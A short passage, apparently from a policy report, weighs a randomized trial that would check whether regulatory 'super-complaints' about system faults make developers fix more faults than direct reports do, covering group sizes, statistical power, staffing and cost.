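Random selection would help separate the procedure's effect from these ordinary improvements. Evaluators could collect 40 faults, leaving out any that threatened lives, then choose 20 at random for super-complaints and report the other 20 only to the developers. If developers fixed 15 of the first group and six of the second, the procedure probably had an effect. If they fixed 12 and nine, the gap could easily be due to chance.

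Twenty complaints in two years would be more than the known total for consumer markets from 2001 to 2018, and would need about a dozen full-time staff. With ten faults in each group, the trial could detect only a very large effect, such as nine faults fixed in one group and three in the other. If developers fixed faults in both groups about equally often, and most of the complaints concerned problems the regulator already knew about, the money would be better spent on the regulator's own tests.
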